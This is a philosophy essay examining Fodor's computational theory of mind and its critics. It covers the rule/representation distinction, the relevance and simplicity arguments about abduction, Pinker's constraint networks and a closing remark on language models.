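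At some point, a thinker must move from premises to a conclusion without first consulting another thought that permits the move. Fodor's theory describes a mechanism that can do this. The device that reasons by modus ponens stores A and B as strings, but it has no string that states modus ponens, and it writes Z because of how it is built. This distinction between a rule and a representation of the rule stops Carroll's regress, and Fodor also needed it to answer Dennett's example of the chess program.

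Boghossian doesn't think this settles the matter. Wright (2012) reports his view that locating the process below the level of the person doesn't help, at least for reasoning in which she can become aware of why she is moving from some beliefs to others. Wright agrees that this follows from the Taking Condition, and concludes that we should drop the condition. Smithies also argues for dropping it in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, because it can't plausibly explain all the knowledge people ordinarily seem to gain by inference. In *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, Boghossian (2018) still defends an "agential" conception, on which inferring is something a thinker does.

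Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Inferential Transitions*, offer a compromise that suits Fodor. They hold that a thinker implicitly takes her premises to support her conclusion whenever a rule built into her mind guides her from one sentence-like representation to another. This is a plausible account of the woman choosing her shoes. Unlike the device, she would mention the rain if asked why she thought the streets were wet, but giving reasons is an ability beyond inference itself. Someone who checks a long proof does form beliefs about which lines support which, but she then has to reason from those beliefs. If she always needed another belief about support to do so, she would face the Tortoise's regress.

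### Shape, syntax and meaning

Kuczynski also argues, without relying on recognition, that Fodor confuses two meanings of "form", grammatical structure and physical shape. Any shape could have any grammatical structure. In a language just like English except that "and" and "or" have swapped meanings, the conclusion about Fred would mean that he is both an elephant and an aardvark. Similarly, anyone can add 172 and 35 by writing the right shapes in the right columns, but the result is a truth about numbers only if "1" means one, "2" means two and so on. Kuczynski concludes that computing requires a good deal of knowledge about meaning, so thinking can't basically consist in computing.

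Kuczynski is right that shape alone doesn't determine grammar, but the explanation of the modus ponens device doesn't assume that it does. It requires the device's rule to fit what its symbols mean, and the rule can fit without the device knowing that it does. He also notes that functionalists take the meaning of a brain state to depend on its causal role, not its shape. He counts this against the theory, but it lets a functionalist say that an inner string is a conditional partly because of how the machine uses it.

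Words like "he" and "now" cause more trouble. A speaker can point to John and say "he is tired", then point to Fred and say "he is not tired". A machine that processed only the words would find a contradiction. The language of thought could avoid this by using a separate symbol for each person and each time, like numbered files. The machine would not have to identify whom a file was about, as long as it kept the files apart. If it used one file for two people, it would make the kind of mistake that people make. For example, if Ruth doesn't realise that two men are twins, she may conclude that one man crossed the town in a minute. Still, something has to open the right file when John walks in, and syntactic rules can't do that by themselves.

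### One belief and three plans

So the classical version has a defensible account of deduction. But Ruth can't deduce whether the street is wet because it rained or because somebody washed it. She needs abduction for that, and Fodor thought no classical machine could do it.

In *The Modularity of Mind*, Fodor had described two features of the central processes that fix a person's beliefs. They are *isotropic*, which means that any belief might be relevant to any other. They are also *Quinean*, after the philosopher W. V. Quine, which means that how well supported a belief is depends on the person's whole set of beliefs, for example on how simple it makes that set. Pinker, in *So How Does the Mind Work?*, illustrates the idea with the definition of art. The definition might depend on whether all human cultures have art, which might depend on how old art is, which might depend on the radiocarbon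 dates of cave paintings. A discovery about radioactive decay could therefore give someone a reason to change her mind about art.

In *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way*, Fodor (2000) used these features to argue against the classical version of the theory. Collins (2001), in *Fodor Encapsulated*, explains the idea with a vending machine. A fifty-pence coin works the machine through its size, shape and density, not through its value, which depends on banks and laws outside the machine. Likewise, a symbol in a classical computer can have effects only through its local features, meaning its own parts and their arrangement. If a person's thinking also responds to something that depends on her other beliefs, a classical computer can't think as she does.

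Fodor's example is the thought that there will be no wind tomorrow, which complicates a plan to sail to Chicago but not a plan to drive there. The same thought can also simplify a plan. Suppose Ruth is considering three ways to spend Saturday, and we measure a plan's complexity by its number of steps.

| Plan | Steps if she expects wind | Steps if she expects none | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sail to the island | rig the boat, sail out, sail back | borrow a motor, buy fuel, fit the motor, motor out, motor back | +2 |
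| Lunch in the garden | put up a windbreak, weigh down the tablecloth, carry out the food | carry out the food | −2 |
| Visit a museum | take the bus, buy a ticket | take the bus, buy a ticket | 0 |

The inner sentence NO WIND TOMORROW has the same parts in the same order in every row. Fodor's argument, somewhat shortened, runs as follows:

1. How much a belief complicates or simplifies a plan or a theory makes a difference to how people think.
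2. If the classical version is true, this difference must come from the belief's syntax.
3. The syntax is the same whichever plan the belief joins.
4. So the belief must complicate every plan by the same amount.
5. It doesn't, so the classical version is false.

### The same contribution with different results

Ludwig and Schneider (2008), in *Fodor's Challenge to the Classical Computational Theory of Mind*, reject the fourth step. A thing can make the same contribution to everything we add it to and still have different effects. A gram of matter has the same mass wherever we add it, but it makes almost no difference to the size of the Moon and could have an enormous effect on a star about to collapse under its own weight.

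Fodor had drawn this distinction himself. In his example, adding the sentence "John loves Mary" to a text of ten words gives an odd number of words, while adding it to a text of eleven gives an even number. He said the sentence contributes three words both times, and only the result depends on the context. He denied that simplicity works this way, but his definition implies that it does. He defined the simplicity of a belief as whatever determines how much the belief complicates any theory we add it to. A property that does this for every theory can't change from one theory to the next. Since its effects do change, the fourth step is false by Fodor's own definition, and Ludwig and Schneider call the argument self-defeating.

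They also try to repair it by supposing that a belief is simple or complicated in the same sense as a theory, and that amounts of the same kind of thing always add up. But adding identical parts can make a whole simpler or more complicated, even when the same measure applies to the parts and the whole. For example, three equal squares arranged in an L make a figure with six sides. Adding a fourth square in the corner makes a large square, which has four sides. Adding a fifth against the large square, level with its bottom edge, brings the number of sides back to six.

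Ruth's Saturday is no harder for a machine. The plan to sail includes a step that requires WIND, and the plan for lunch includes two steps that only deal with WIND. A program can compare each step with NO WIND TOMORROW, replace the step that requires WIND, and delete the two that deal with it. It gets +2, −2 and 0 just by matching shapes. Pinker similarly remarks about Chicago that even the stupidest reasoning system would check for wind before sailing and not before driving.

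This reply convincingly answers an argument that the classical version *must* fail, but it doesn't show that the classical version succeeds. Ludwig and Schneider admit that a definition like Fodor's might fail to pick out any property at all. They accept that the question is empirical, but think it more likely that the fixed features of beliefs explain their varying effects, because causes have worked that way elsewhere in nature. Kepler's laws, for example, mention planets, but physicists later explained them by laws that don't.

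### The cost of finding what matters

The program for Ruth's Saturday works because somebody has already listed which steps depend on the wind. Ruth had no such list, yet out of everything she believes, she thought of the tablecloth and not the price of potatoes. Ludwig and Schneider call the question of how people pick out the relevant beliefs the relevance problem, and insist that it is separate from the argument about simplicity. A machine could in principle find everything relevant by checking all its beliefs, but this might take far too long.

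Suppose Ruth has 100,000 beliefs and can make a million comparisons a second. Checking a new belief against each of the others would take a tenth of a second. But some consequences follow only from several beliefs together. There are about five billion pairs of beliefs, and checking the new one against each pair would take nearly an hour and a half. Checking it against every group of three would take more than five years.

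Fodor considered a way to avoid the limits of local processing. If a machine treated all its beliefs as one long sentence, every relation between them would be a local feature of that sentence. But each step of its reasoning would then have to process the whole sentence, which he thought no real mind could do.

Fodor also did not think that rules of thumb would help. He argued that choosing one can depend on as much background knowledge as the original question did. Suppose a man can't decide whether to invest in potatoes, so he follows an adviser. He then has to decide how far to trust the adviser. If the advice comes from Dow Jones, it matters a good deal that the question is about finance.

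Pinker answers that this would be a problem if people chose their rules well, but they often don't. They invest because everyone else is, because a brother-in-law recommends it, or because a stranger on the telephone sounds confident. A theory of the mind has to explain how people reach their beliefs, including the bad ones.

This is a good answer about investors, but people do seem good at noticing what matters in ordinary life. Suppose Ruth has concluded that street cleaners washed her street. A neighbour mentions that the cleaners are on strike, and she drops the idea at once, though she had probably never connected strikes with wet streets. Schneider, writing alone in *Yes, it does*, accepts that relevance is a serious research problem, but denies that it justifies Fodor's expectation that computational psychologists will fail to explain thought.

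### Scientists and everyone else

Much of Fodor's evidence that thinking is isotropic and Quinean came from the history of science. *On Fodor's Problem* objects that science is a poor model for a single mind. Scientists work together, write things down and may take decades to change their views, whereas one person's thinking usually takes seconds or minutes. Pinker adds that historians tend to leave out the false starts. Fodor had anticipated the objection to using science as a model, and replied that the human mind can hardly have changed radically a few hundred years ago. Pinker fairly calls this reply beside the point, because the relevant difference is between one mind and a whole community, at any date.

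In *On Fodor's Problem*, Peter Carruthers goes on to sketch how one person might manage. He starts with how people decide whether to believe what others tell them. A woman who hears "buffaloes are dangerous" doesn't have to consult all her beliefs. If her memory is organised by content, she can look up what she believes about buffaloes and about harmless things, and check whether any of it directly conflicts with the statement. Even children under four reject statements such as "fish live in trees". To judge relevance, a listener can start with the most obvious interpretation of a remark, draw conclusions from it and stop when she has learned enough to justify the effort. Carruthers suggests that people apply the same habits to sentences they say to themselves, preferring those that are simple and informative and that agree with what they remember.

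The search Carruthers describes would quickly find a conflict between two beliefs about buffaloes. It is less clear whether the search would find a conflict that emerges only from four beliefs on different subjects, though people often miss those too. Carruthers says a detailed solution would require a worked-out computational model of the whole mind, and he offers only a direction for research.

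Wilson (2004), in *What Computations (Still, Still) Can't Do*, argues that Fodor confuses the products of thinking with the process. People tend to keep their old beliefs unless they have a reason to change them. This is a fact about their beliefs as a whole, but it doesn't follow that any process in their heads examines all of them. Wilson also denies that computation is local. The shapes "A" and "if A then B" lead to "B" only in a system that has a rule such as modus ponens, so a shape's effect depends on the system around it.

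The first of these arguments is stronger. The second is true but doesn't help with relevance, since a system can have excellent rules and still be unable to find the beliefs to apply them to. Wilson also observes that people evidently cope with the problem, so there must be a way, and he expects it to be a collection of imperfect shortcuts. Fodor could agree that there is a way and still ask why it should be computational.

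### Pinker's broader notion of computation

Fodor's book was largely an attack on Pinker's *How the Mind Works* (1997), and its title was a reply to Pinker's. Pinker's main defence is that he never held the view Fodor attacked. Fodor asks whether the mind is "interestingly like" a Turing machine, but Pinker had used "computation" to mean any physical process whose steps reliably mirror good reasoning, including processes that run in parallel or use degrees of confidence.

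Pinker proposes that people perform abduction with *constraint satisfaction networks*. Each unit stands for a possible fact, with positive connections between facts that support each other and negative connections between facts that conflict. Suppose one unit stands for "it rained" and another for "somebody washed the street". Seeing the wet street adds 1 to both. Rain is common, so its unit gets another 0.5. A unit that is on subtracts 1 from the other, since one explanation is enough. In each round, a unit is on if its total is above zero. After the third round, Ruth notices that the garden is dry, which subtracts 2 from the rain unit.

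| Round | Total for rain | Total for washing | On after this round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1 | both |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | rain |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0 | rain |
| 4 (dry garden) | −0.5 | 0 | neither |
| 5 | −0.5 | 1 | washing |
| 6 | −1.5 | 1 | washing |

The network first settles on rain and then switches to a different answer. Each of the two units responds only to its own connections, yet the network ends up with the explanation that best fits the evidence. Fodor said a classical machine could not produce this kind of global result from local steps.

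But the network has no connection for strikes. If Ruth hears that the street cleaners are not working, the unit for washing stays on until somebody adds that connection. Pinker can say that a larger network would bring the strike to mind because both beliefs are about street cleaners. He gives the example of someone who thinks of liquid mercury, is reminded of liquid water, remembers that water is liquid only at some temperatures, and concludes that the same may be true of mercury. This may well be how it happens, but the larger network must already have useful connections between a great many beliefs, and Pinker's small examples don't show where those connections come from. He admits that all current models have many shortcomings.

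Language models now provide an answer to that question. They learn such connections by learning to predict text, without a programmer listing which facts bear on which. A model relates each word to all the earlier words in a conversation and draws on general knowledge stored across its weights, so it needn't search through its beliefs one at a time. Current models easily handle everyday cases like the strike, on nearly any subject. Fodor wrote in 2000 that nobody had the slightest idea what sort of architecture could accommodate abduction, but that is no longer true. People may perform abduction differently, but a trained network is at least a remotely plausible account of how they do it.

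None of this saves the classical version of the theory. Pinker agrees with Fodor that the simplest networks can't represent the logical structure of thoughts, and he puts his hopes in hybrids of networks and symbols. In a hybrid, the symbols would represent that structure, while the network would do most of the searching for relevant information. Deduction would still be classical, but abduction would be computational mainly in the broad sense.

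### Fodor's change of mind and the argument of 1975

In 2000, Fodor advised psychologists to do nothing about abduction until someone had a good idea, and to study vision, speech and the grammatical analysis of sentences in the meantime. He had given Dennett a similar answer in 1991, saying that some problems cannot be solved while key ideas are missing. By then he trusted the computational theory for perception but not for most reasoning, which is almost the reverse of the objection that the theory explains only inference.

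Yet in the same book of 2000, Fodor called the computational theory by far the best theory of cognition available and "the only one we've got that's worth the bother of a serious discussion". In *How the mind works* (Fodor, 2006), he describes the history of cognitive science as largely one of finding out how much nobody knows. He even says that psychologists don't know whether brain processes carry out cognitive ones, though many assume they do for lack of anything better.

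The two positions are consistent, since the only theory worth discussing can still be false of most of the mind. But they considerably weaken the 1975 argument. Fodor had used choice, concept learning and perception to support the claim that the theory had no rival. Choice and concept learning are ways of making plans and fixing beliefs, which he later counted as central processes. So by 2000 he thought the classical version was unlikely to explain two of his three original cases.

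The earlier models seemed to explain more than they did because Fodor had already done the hard part, which was choosing what was relevant. When Ruth chose between the bus and walking, her table listed the rain and the roadworks. The model explains what she does with the table, but not why it lists those two things out of so many others. Likewise, an experimenter told the subjects who sorted cards that only colour and shape mattered.

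Fodor's idea of simplicity had also changed. In 1975 he thought the simplicity of a hypothesis depended on its wording, which gave him a reason to believe in an inner language. In 2000 he used simplicity to argue that thinking responds to something other than syntax. He could reconcile the two views by distinguishing the length of a hypothesis from its effect on a person's other beliefs. Length may be all that matters when she is sorting cards. When she is trying to work out why her street is wet, the effect on her other beliefs matters more, and the 1975 model leaves it out.

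Fodor also admitted in 1975 that learning could not count as computation without a formal account of how people come to hold their beliefs. By 2000 he thought nobody had given one or was about to. By his own standard, he should then have withdrawn, or at least suspended, the claim that learning is computation.

Fodor's advice to wait is also hard to reconcile with his third premise, that a remotely plausible theory is better than none. Wilson quotes him making fun of the argument "some theory must work, this is some theory, therefore this theory must work", although he adds that it is often quite a good one. It is also rather close to Fodor's own argument of 1975. Fodor could reply that the premise doesn't apply because no existing theory of abduction is even remotely plausible. But constraint networks and rules of thumb met that low standard in 2000 about as well as the hypothesis-testing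 model of learning had in 1975.

His doubts weaken the case for computation more than the case for mental representations. The puzzle about abduction is how a person's beliefs about strikes, gardens and street cleaners come to bear on one another, so it arises only if she has such beliefs.
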